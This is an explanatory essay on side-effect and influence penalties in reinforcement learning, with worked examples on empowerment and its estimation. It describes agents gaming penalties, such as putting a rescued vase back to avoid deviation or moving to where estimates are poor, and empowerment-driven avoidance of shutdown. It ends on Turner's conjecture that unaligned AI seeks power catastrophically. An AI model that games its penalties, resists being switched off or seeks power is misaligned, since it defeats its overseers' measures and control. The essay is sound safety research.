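# Penalising an AI agent's influence instead of its side effects

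## What are side effects, and how can an agent be penalised for them?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training shifts the agent toward behaviour that earns more reward. The person who writes the reward usually has one job in mind. A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the job did not require and the reward does not cover. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over furniture on its way to the dirt. Because the reward does not cover furniture, training does not discourage the robot from knocking it over.

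AI safety researchers have mostly responded with a *change penalty*, which subtracts points when the agent alters its surroundings. A less common idea, which dates from 2016, is an *influence penalty*, which subtracts points for what the agent *could* do from its present position, whether or not it does it.

### The robot, the box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

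Formally, the room is in some *state*, s, which specifies where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The robot picks an *action*, a, such as a step forward. The state then changes, perhaps with some randomness, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the box reaches the far side and 0 at every other step. A *policy*, π, is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state. The robot is trained to raise its *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count for more.

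Many proposed penalties also use two value functions, and the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives their standard definitions. V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π.

Suppose the straight path takes four steps and breaks the vase, the path around it takes six, and γ is 0.9. Going straight earns a return of 0.9³, or 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth step and is discounted three times. Going around earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. If the robot acts optimally after its first step, Q is 0.729 for stepping forward and 0.590 for stepping aside, so it steps forward. It breaks the vase because doing so saves two steps and carries no penalty.

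### Why a list of forbidden acts runs out

A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but may not manage to think of every other kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there may be many different kinds of "vase". The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues raised the same worry in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* about a system that builds a house for a homeless family. A designer can penalise it for tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials, but can't foresee all the similar harms.

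The list also has to grow with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer who adds a clause against killing people to an AI's goal, then finds that a more powerful system also needs clauses against imprisoning them or making them unhappy.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, attributed the difficulty to the reward having two parts. One part concerns the task and is relatively easy for designers to specify, because the task is why they built the agent. The other part concerns the rest of the environment and has to cover everything that should stay as it is. This resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A full account of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well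 as what it changes.

One shortcut is to fill in the missing part of the reward with "leave things roughly as they are". This is a fair first guess because people have already arranged most of the places they live and work in to suit themselves, but it can be wrong. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, which a penalty on change would discourage. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, told the podcast AXRP that she saw work on side effects as a minimalistic kind of value alignment, since a general rule such as "have little impact" may be easier to specify than everything people care about. But she doubted that a measure of impact could be useful without any information about human preferences.

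### Task reward minus a penalty

Most proposals share one form:

total reward at time t = R(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

R is the task reward. The *baseline* b_t is the state the designer compares against, and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The *penalty weight* λ is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

Subtracting points for damage, instead of forbidding it, lets an agent cause damage when the reward for doing so is large enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes however large the reward. With a subtracted penalty, the small gain from walking through the vase is less than the penalty for breaking it, while the large reward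 for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

This works only if λ is neither too small nor too large. Suppose the robot receives a single penalty on delivery, λ for having moved the box plus another λ if the vase has broken. The straight path then returns 0.729 × (1 − 2λ), the way round returns 0.590 × (1 − λ), and standing still returns 0. The way round is best when λ is between about 0.16 and 1. If λ is smaller, the robot still breaks the vase, and if it is larger, the robot never delivers the box, because the penalty also counts the box's new position as a change.

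In a toy case, a designer can calculate that range. In practice, designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to work. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm, and they credit Armstrong and Levinstein with observing that the useful range can be very small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with a procedure that recalibrates λ while the agent operates, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

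### A change from what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues rejected this option because the agent would be penalised for every difference from that state, including differences it did not cause, and so would resist other agents' actions and natural changes. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave the example of a clock, whose moving hands would add to the agent's penalty unless it stopped the clock.

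Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show the same fault. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty behaves well here, but penalties that measure change from the starting state can make it push the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change.

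The usual fix is to compare the world with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. The designer gives the agent a do-nothing action, the *no-op* or ∅, and takes as the baseline the state that a long run of no-ops would have produced. The clock's hands still move in that world and the person still eats the sushi, so the agent is no longer penalised for either. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a more literal version, which compares the actual world with one where the AI never turned on. They suggested sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas, which would have a tiny chance of blocking it, so that such a world would be a real possibility. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes comparison with inaction as the typical choice in work on side effects.

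But doing nothing is not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, which falls if the robot suddenly stops. The baseline then includes a smashed box, so carrying the box safely to its destination counts as a deviation. Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a highway has the same problem, and starting the baseline when the agent took over doesn't help if the car was already moving. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the no-op with a policy that the designer knows to be safe, if clumsy, and improving on it. Lindner and colleagues regard designing such a policy as an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that it is often hard to define "doing nothing" outside toy environments.

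The inaction baseline has a second fault when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt that will carry it to destruction, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every moment it stays intact after the rescue counts as a deviation. Once the agent has collected the reward, it can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar danger that a system built to construct a house could finish it and then keep the owner out to lower its measured impact.

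Turner and colleagues therefore restarted the comparison at every step. Their *stepwise* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Each action is then penalised only once, and the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent sets it on the belt, the designer has to simulate some way into the future. The heavy box is still a problem, arguably a worse one, because letting go is now the no-op, which by definition carries no penalty.

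Even with a sound baseline, the designer still has to choose d. A spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as constant change, depending on how the designer describes the state. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose the reaction with the least waste even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off only oxygen. More refined measures track which states or goals the agent can still reach, which is already close to measuring its ability.

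### The bucket of water

Amodei and colleagues listed five broad approaches to side effects. One of them, "Penalize Influence", would keep the agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage, even where those positions are convenient. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it does not intend to use the water there.

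Suppose the robot carries the bucket through the room, spills nothing and leaves by the far door. The room ends up exactly as it would have been in the no-op world, so a change penalty is close to zero. That is appropriate if everything goes to plan. But the robot may trip, its training may have left it with a bad habit that only shows up in this room, or the reward may mistakenly favour pouring water. Any of these can lead to water ruining the equipment, which couldn't happen if the bucket had stayed outside.

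In the formula, the deviation d gives way to a quantity I that depends on what the agent could bring about from where it stands:

total reward at time t = R(s_t) − λ · I(s_t)

In this plain form, the penalty needs no baseline. Amodei and colleagues suggested using empowerment as I. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its future, and researchers more often use it as a reward. They noted that simply subtracting it "would not quite work". They did not test the proposal, which takes up a few paragraphs and ends with a call for better variants.

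Penalising an agent's influence instead of its side effects raises three questions: how to measure influence, whether reducing it prevents harm, and whether an agent under such a penalty can still do its job.

Influence is hard to measure because it comes in many forms. A bucket of water, a key and a password to the building's heating system each let a robot do more, but these gains have no obvious common unit.

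A robot that has left its bucket in the corridor can still do harm by walking into the vase. Amodei and colleagues proposed the influence penalty as an addition to penalties on side effects, and did not suggest it could replace them. How much it would add depends on how often an agent can do serious damage only from the kind of position the penalty discourages.

Penalties can also make agents less successful at their tasks, even when they target only harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on such damage cut the rate of harm among the favours set as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. In the extreme case, *RLVP* (2026) trained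 agents on a penalty with no task reward, and task success fell to zero in every run. An influence penalty could easily reduce task success more than a change penalty does, because an agent can often finish a job without disturbing much else, but it can't finish one that it has no means of doing, such as mopping a floor without water.

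## What is empowerment, and why are agents usually rewarded for it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions determines the state that follows. A robot in a locked cupboard has little empowerment, because it ends up in the cupboard whatever it does, while a robot in an open hall has more. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They wanted a general drive that could guide an animal or a robot when it has no particular task, and were not working on AI safety.

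Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew to explain the motive. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to have the option. They don't reach that preference by comparing all the lives they might lead with and without a corkscrew.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured an agent's options using information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to calculate how much information a noisy communication line can carry. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as what is received.

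### A switch that sometimes fails

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a random quantity X before anyone has observed it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

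*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one quantity, X, reduces the uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a robot sets a lamp's switch to "on" or "off" (X), and 10% of the time the lamp (Y) ends up in the opposite state. If the robot picks each setting half the time, the lamp is also on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the setting still doesn't know whether the switch failed, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

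That figure depends on the robot's habits. If it chooses "on" 90% of the time, the lamp is on 82% of the time, H(Y) falls to 0.68 bits and the mutual information falls to 0.21. If it always chooses "on", the mutual information is zero. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest value over every possible way of choosing:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

This switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, reached when the robot chooses each setting half the time. A switch that fails half the time has a capacity of zero, because the lamp's state doesn't depend on the setting. A switch that fails *every* time has the full 1 bit, because the robot can still produce either state by choosing the opposite setting.

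### n-step empowerment

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to the state after them:

E_n(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s)

Here s is the state the agent starts from, S′ is the state it ends in, and n is the *horizon*. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The agent picks the whole sequence in advance and carries it out without observing what happens along the way, which is called *open-loop* control.

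Empowerment depends on the starting state. If a button toggles a lamp, an agent that knows the lamp is off has 1 bit of empowerment, because pressing the button turns the lamp on and leaving it alone keeps the lamp off. If the calculation ignores the starting state and treats "on" and "off" as equally likely, the result is zero, because the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls this second figure context-free empowerment, and notes that an agent needs the state-dependent kind if empowerment is to guide its actions.

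In the original definition, S′ is the agent's later sensor reading, so only effects that the agent can perceive count. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can push a box in the middle of a grid. If the agent can sense where the box is, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If it can't, empowerment is the same everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box. A designer who wants to penalise influence would therefore do better to use the full state for S′, since otherwise the penalty won't cover changes that the agent can make but not sense.

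### Counting reachable states

The formula becomes much simpler in a world with a finite number of states and no randomness. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one final state, so anyone who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left, and H(S′|A) is zero. The mutual information is just H(S′). Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by spreading its choices so that every reachable state gets the same total probability. With N reachable states, the result is

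E_n(s) = log₂ N

For example, an agent locked in a two-by-two room of four cells can step in any of four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach all four, which gives 2 bits, and a longer horizon adds nothing. If the room is part of a sixteen-cell house and the agent has a key, its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, once the horizon is long enough for it to unlock the door and walk to the farthest cell. If the horizon is too short for it to get through the door, the key adds nothing.

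Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first tried the measure on a maze of ten by ten cells, with the same five actions and a horizon of five steps. There are 3,125 action sequences of that length, but many end in the same cell. Salge and colleagues give a range of 3.46 to 5.52 bits across the maze, or 11 reachable cells from the most cramped spot and 46 from the best one. On open ground, an agent could reach 61.

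The horizon has to suit the world. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room with walls just beyond the neighbouring cells scores the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of a hundred steps, an agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell has the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. When an agent can do everything, no position is better than another, which Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

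### A reward that needs no task

An agent may rarely receive the reward its designer wrote. For example, a robot that earns a point only for leaving a maze can wander for a long time without learning anything. *Intrinsic motivation* addresses this by giving the agent an additional reward, which it computes from its own situation and not from a goal someone has set. Psychologists use the same term for doing something for its own sake.

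Curiosity is the best-known intrinsic reward, which an agent earns for surprises or for improving its predictions. An agent that maximises empowerment instead moves to where it has the most control and has no reason to leave, even if there is nothing more to learn there.

An agent rewarded for empowerment stays away from walls, because they block some of its moves, and picks up a key, because it opens up more cells. A robot keeps its balance because it can do less once it has fallen over, and it avoids being destroyed because that would take its empowerment to zero. The designer doesn't have to mention walls, keys or falling. Salge and colleagues point out that the same formula can cover money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. They also suggest that evolution may have produced animals that behave as if they maximised empowerment, though they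 acknowledge that the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

They warn engineers that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state people want it to reach if that state gives it few options.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tested the idea on a standard problem in control theory. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and at each step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Designers normally reward the controller for keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues gave it no such reward. They computed 10-step empowerment from all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, using the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins, as the outcome. The controller always chose the push that led to the state with higher empowerment.

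The controller balanced the pole. Past a certain angle the pole falls whatever the cart does, so empowerment drops to zero, while near the vertical the controller can still send the pole either way. A leaning pole that is already swinging back up scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the controller could not reach those states by its own pushes. The result is impressive for a controller with no stated goal, although the researchers gave it considerable guidance by choosing the pole's angle as the only outcome that counted.

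Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied empowerment to agents that see their world as pixels. The agents had a horizon of five steps and no external reward. In one test, a locked door separated two rooms and a key lay in the agent's room. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze and would eventually fill it. The agent walled off a corridor with bricks, which was the only way to save itself. In a third, the agent learned to escape a rolling sphere that chased it.

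Mohamed and Rezende presented these tests as maps and traced paths, without success rates, so they show what the reward can produce but give little evidence of how reliably it does so. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) objected that the experiments relied on planning with a forward model, a program that predicts the result of each action, whereas an ordinary learning agent would have to discover those results by trying the actions. The survey judged the work up to then too limited to show that empowerment helps agents learn.

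Researchers also use empowerment purely as a measurement. For example, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to distinguish simulated agents with more agency from those with less.

### How to compute it

When outcomes are random, counting reachable states is not enough, and someone has to find the best distribution over action sequences. For small worlds the standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which dates from 1972. It needs the probability of every final state after every action sequence, and then it works as follows:

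1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each final state is under the current probabilities.
3. For each sequence v, compute d_v, a measure in bits of how far its own outcomes differ from that overall mixture.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d_v, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate of empowerment, the average of the d_v weighted by probability, stops changing.

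The update shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive results. Suppose an agent is in the left cell of a two-cell corridor and has one step to take. It can wait, walk into the wall or step right, and only stepping right moves it. If the three actions are equally likely, the agent stays put two times in three, so d is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, for waiting and for walking into the wall, and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for stepping right. The weighted average is 0.92 bits. The update multiplies the first two probabilities by 1.5 and the third by 3, which after rescaling gives one quarter, one quarter and one half. The agent is now equally likely to end up in either cell, and d is 1 bit for every action. The empowerment is therefore 1 bit, as it should be with two reachable cells.

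Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences at five steps and nearly ten million at ten. The number of states can be even larger. Mohamed and Rezende point out that a black-and-white image of D × D pixels has 2 to the power D² possible states, or 2⁴⁰⁰ for a 20 × 20 image.

Their own method avoids the enumeration. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A|S′), the uncertainty about the actions minus what remains of it after an observer has seen the final state. Mohamed and Rezende trained a neural network, the *decoder*, to look at the first and last states and guess which actions the agent took in between. If q(a|s′, s) is the probability the decoder gives to the true actions, then

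I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + average of log₂ q(a|s′, s)

The right-hand side gets closer to the true value as the decoder's guesses improve, and equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. A second network learns which action sequences to try, and training alternates between this network and the decoder.

For the faulty switch, the true value is 0.53 bits when both settings are equally likely, but the bound depends on the decoder. An untrained decoder that gives each setting a 50% chance, whatever the lamp shows, yields a bound of 0. One that gives a 60% chance to the setting the lamp indicates yields 0.20. The bound reaches 0.53 only when the decoder has learned the correct figure of 90%.

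To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende compared it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which computes empowerment exactly, in worlds of at most 400 states. The two methods gave matching maps. Empowerment was highest in the centre of a single large room and, in the two-room world, near the doors. In the two-room world, the learned values explained 90% of the variation in the exact ones (R² = 0.90). This check only works in worlds small enough for the exact calculation, so the method's accuracy in larger worlds is less certain.

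### What an agent could do and what it does

Capacity concerns what an agent *could* do. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining that someone has removed a robot's controller and is studying the body that remains. The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum may not resemble anything the robot will ever do.

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour. It can't exceed the capacity, which is the maximum over all possible behaviours, including the actual one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the corresponding inequality for agents that react to what they see. The gap between the two can be large. The robot that sets its switch to "on" 90% of the time has a capacity of 0.53 bits and an effective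 empowerment of 0.21 bits. A delivery robot that always takes the same route through a predictable building has an effective empowerment of zero, even if it carries keys to every room.

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because researchers can use records of what the agent did. It may be the only practical choice for an agent with too many possible actions to search through, such as a language model. But it does not address the original worry about influence well. A robot that carries a bucket of water past electronics without pouring it has still gained the capacity to damage them, and a penalty on effective empowerment would not account for the water.

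Even the usual capacity figure understates what an agent can do, because it is calculated as if the agent chose all its actions in advance. If the robot gets two turns at the faulty switch but has to fix both moves beforehand, it can still do no better than 90%, and its empowerment stays at 0.53 bits. If it can check the lamp after the first turn and try again only when the lamp is wrong, it gets the state it wants 99% of the time, and its empowerment rises to 0.92 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a *closed-loop* version, in which each action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Salge and colleagues had expected the difference to be small in most settings and the extra computation to be considerable.

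### Infinite empowerment

The definition fails for a robot moving through continuous space if the world has no noise. Suppose the robot can stop at any point on a one-metre track and a perfect sensor reads its position. A choice among ten points carries 3.3 bits, and a choice among a million carries 20. Nothing limits how finely the robot can divide the track, so the capacity is infinite. It would also be infinite on a one-centimetre track, so the measure can't distinguish a confined robot from a free one.

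Noise in real sensors and motors keeps true empowerment finite, but a simulator may have no noise. One remedy is to group positions into bins and count the bins. Salge and colleagues show that this can mislead. If an agent moves in steps of 0.2 and the designer rounds positions to whole numbers, the agent seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because a rounding boundary lies at 1.5.

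Another remedy is to add noise to the model. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds random error to the sensor and treats sensor readings as a roughly linear function of actions. It then computes the capacity with a standard method that divides a limited amount of action "power" among the directions in which the agent can push the system. The result depends on how much noise and power the designer assumes.

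Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, replace the count of reachable states with the volume of the region an agent can reach:

E_T(x) = log λ(R_T(x))

R_T(x) is the set of states that the agent can be in after time T if it starts at x and hits nothing on the way, and λ is the volume of that set. Daubt and Redder start their justification from the noisy case. If a small amount of noise of size ε affects every state equally, the capacity is roughly the log-volume minus a term that depends only on ε. As ε shrinks, that term sends the capacity to infinity, but by the same amount in every state, so Daubt and Redder can drop it without changing the ranking of states. With logarithms to base 2, a robot that can reach four square metres scores 2 bits more than one that can reach one square metre. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because changing from metres to centimetres shifts every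 score by the same amount.

In practice they estimate the region by simulating some of the possible manoeuvres, drawing an outline around the end points and subtracting the parts that lead to collisions. This can overstate the region by filling in gaps and understate it by missing unusual manoeuvres.

They tried the measure on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle to a target. The ordinary reward rose as the drone got closer to the target. The new reward multiplied this by log(cλ), which is positive only when the reachable volume λ exceeds 1/c, so a smaller c requires more room. (The paper gives the threshold as c, but its formula implies 1/c.) Over 100 layouts, the drone succeeded 82% of the time with the ordinary reward. With the new reward, it succeeded 89% of the time when c was 10, 92% when c was 1 and 99% when c was 0.5. The safest drone took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle,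 compared with 6.56 seconds for the drone with the ordinary reward.

This is better evidence that rewarding empowerment helps an agent learn than the survey had in 2019, although Daubt and Redder ran no significance tests or comparisons with other safety methods. Safety here also means the drone's own safety. It crashes less because it keeps more room to manoeuvre.

### Changing the sign

An influence penalty would subtract empowerment from the agent's reward, whereas these researchers add it. This changes only a sign in the formula, but the estimate of empowerment has to meet different requirements.

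Suppose a researcher rewards an agent for a lower bound on its empowerment, and the bound is estimated at 3 bits. If the averages used in the estimate are accurate, the agent's empowerment is at least 3 bits. Training can raise the bound by giving the agent more influence or by improving the decoder, and either suits the researcher's purpose.

Now suppose the researcher subtracts the bound from the reward, and the bound is 0.20 bits. The agent may have that little influence, or it may be standing at the switch worth 0.53 bits with a half-trained decoder. Training for a low penalty favours both cases equally, so the agent can lower its penalty without giving up any influence by moving to places where the decoder guesses badly, such as rooms it has rarely visited.

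Other shortcuts also underestimate empowerment. Capacity is a maximum, so a search that misses the best action sequences gives too low an estimate. If no sampled sequence takes the key to the door, for example, the key seems worthless. Open-loop estimates leave out whatever the agent could achieve by observing results and adjusting its actions. These underestimates do little harm when the aim is to find states with more influence, but a penalty based on them could leave an agent with a great deal of influence that the estimate missed.

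A penalty is safer if it uses an upper bound on the agent's influence, which may overstate that influence but never understates it. In small worlds with known rules, Blahut–Arimoto provides an upper bound without extra computation, because the largest d_v in any round is never below the true capacity. In the two-cell corridor, the first round places the capacity between 0.92 and 1.58 bits, and the two bounds are equal after the second.

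Empowerment is much harder to estimate in large worlds. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that even a high-confidence lower bound takes an exponential number of samples without assumptions about the data. An upper bound is always available, because an agent can't convey more information than its choice of actions contains. With five possible actions at each of five steps, that bound is 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6 bits. But it is the same in a locked cupboard as in an open hall, so subtracting it from the reward would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

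## When do a penalty on change and a penalty on influence disagree?

A change penalty depends on what has happened to the room, while an influence penalty depends on what the robot could do next. Either penalty can be high while the other is low, so there are four cases.

Suppose a robot drills through a wall to get into a storeroom. It has changed the building and can now handle everything inside, so both penalties rise. If it breaks a vase on its way, only the change penalty rises, because breaking it gives the robot no new abilities. (Its influence may even fall, since it can no longer choose whether to break the vase.) If it reads a door code off a note, only the influence penalty rises, because it can now open the door but hasn't moved anything in the building. If it waits in the corridor, neither penalty rises.

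Although an influence penalty misses the harm of breaking the vase, a change penalty can discourage something harmless. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the stepwise baseline, imagined an AI that rearranges stars too far away for anyone ever to reach. The change is enormous, but it would harm hardly anyone except astronomers, and it gives the AI no more ability to affect people's lives.

### A tank of water and eight machines

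Suppose a robot must carry a tank of water to plants across a room that holds eight machines. Crossing the room takes four steps. The robot is among the machines after each of the first three and waters the plants on the fourth. Taking a corridor around the room takes six steps. The reward for watering the plants is 1 and γ is 0.9, so without a penalty, the return is 0.729 for crossing the room and 0.590 for taking the corridor, the same as in the example of the robot and the vase.

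The change penalty is λ for each machine that gets wet. If all goes well, the robot wets none of them on either route, so it crosses the room however large λ is.

For the influence penalty, suppose the tank has a spray arm that can wet any selection of the eight machines in one step. For simplicity, we count only the machines' condition as the outcome and use a horizon of one step. Each machine can end up wet or dry, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, and the robot has log₂ 256 = 8 bits of influence inside the room. It has none in the corridor, where it can't wet a machine within one step, or once it has emptied the tank.

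If λ is 0.01 per bit, the penalty for each step inside the room is 0.08. After discounting, the penalties for the three steps total 0.08 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or 0.217. Crossing now returns 0.729 − 0.217 = 0.512. The corridor still returns 0.590, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot takes the corridor whenever λ is above about 0.0064. If someone closes the corridor, the robot still crosses the room if λ is below about 0.034, and stays where it is if λ is higher. Between the two values, the robot avoids the machines when it can and walks past them when it has to, which is probably what the designer wants.

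The result also depends on how much water the robot has. With enough for only one machine, there are nine possible outcomes (any one machine wet, or none), and the robot's influence is 3.17 bits. The penalty for crossing is then only 0.086, which leaves a return of 0.643, so the robot crosses.

A longer horizon can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose it is long enough for a robot anywhere in the corridor to turn back, enter the room and spray. Each step with a full tank then counts for 8 bits on either route, and the corridor has two more such steps. The corridor's return falls to 0.263, while crossing the room still returns 0.512. The robot goes through the room because getting rid of the water quickly now lowers the penalty. Under an influence penalty, the detour is the better route only if the horizon is too short for the robot to come back.

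### A robot that knows it can trip

People usually keep water away from electronics because something may go wrong. A change penalty already covers the robot's own accidents if the agent's model includes them, because a reinforcement learning agent maximises *expected* return, which is an average over every outcome its model allows.

For example, suppose the robot trips on one crossing in ten and wets four machines each time, an average of 0.4 machines per crossing. With a change penalty of 1 point per wet machine, applied on delivery, crossing returns 0.729 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.437. That is less than the corridor's 0.590, so the robot takes the corridor even without an influence penalty.

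A steadier robot that trips once in a hundred crossings gets 0.729 × (1 − 0.04), or 0.700, and goes through the room. This is the right decision if a wet machine is only as bad as a delivery is good. The influence penalty with λ at 0.01 sends both robots around, because both *could* wet the machines. For a robot that can accurately predict how often it trips, the influence penalty mostly adds caution that isn't justified by the values the designer assigned to the outcomes.

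An influence penalty adds protection when the robot's predictions leave something out. Suppose that when the robot is halfway across the room, an operator tells it to wash everything within reach. When the robot chose its route, it assumed its goal wouldn't change, so it expected no wet machines. A change penalty gave it no reason to stay out of the room. An influence penalty did, because the robot's ability to wet the machines doesn't depend on its goal. The same is true if a stranger takes over the controls.

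A mistake in the original reward is harder to guard against. Suppose the robot's dirt detector treats dust on the machines as dirt, and the robot earns points for washing it off. The robot then plans to spray the machines, and the influence penalty only reduces the plan's score. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for three steps in the room is 0.217 points, which will deter the robot if the mistaken reward is worth 0.1 points but not if it is worth 1 point. The influence penalty works better against errors that would take effect only once the robot is among the machines, because those errors give it no reason to enter.

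A visitor could also pick up the tank the robot brings and pour the water over the machines. If the robot's model of the room includes visitors, a change penalty can count this too. If it doesn't, an influence penalty helps by keeping the tank outside, but the penalty applies only while the robot is holding the tank. If the robot sets the tank down among the machines and walks away, its own influence falls to zero, but anyone can still use the water.

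None of this helps if the model is wrong about the physical world. The robot estimates its influence with the same model it uses to predict changes. If it has not learned that water damages electronics, neither estimate will include the damage.

### Does great harm require power?

A few wet machines are a small loss, and most designers would not accept much inconvenience to avoid risking it. The case for an influence penalty is stronger if the worst harms almost always involve an AI gaining power. Turner proposed something like this in 2020, called the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. According to the conjecture, when an AI has an unaligned goal, the best ways of pursuing it tend to end in catastrophe because the AI has an incentive to seek power.

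Turner calls a goal aligned if the best ways of pursuing it lead to what people want. He calls an event a catastrophe if it destroys someone's ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would for nearly everyone. Power is roughly the ability to achieve many different goals, which he also defines mathematically.

He derives the conjecture from two claims:

1. As long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve a great deal of what they value. Human values are complicated, but people with time, energy and resources can usually repair a loss in one place or make up for it in another.
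2. An AI would realistically take that control away only because doing so helps with its own goal. Turner makes an exception for "evil" goals, which value harm for its own sake.

The second claim is based on competition for resources. Turner describes two agents that have the same reward function, which rewards each agent for its own power. They still end up in conflict, because each could do more if it had the other's resources.

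Power does not always work this way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they will accept any topping someone suggests. Each has complete power over the order without having taken it from the others. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the situation that worries Turner.

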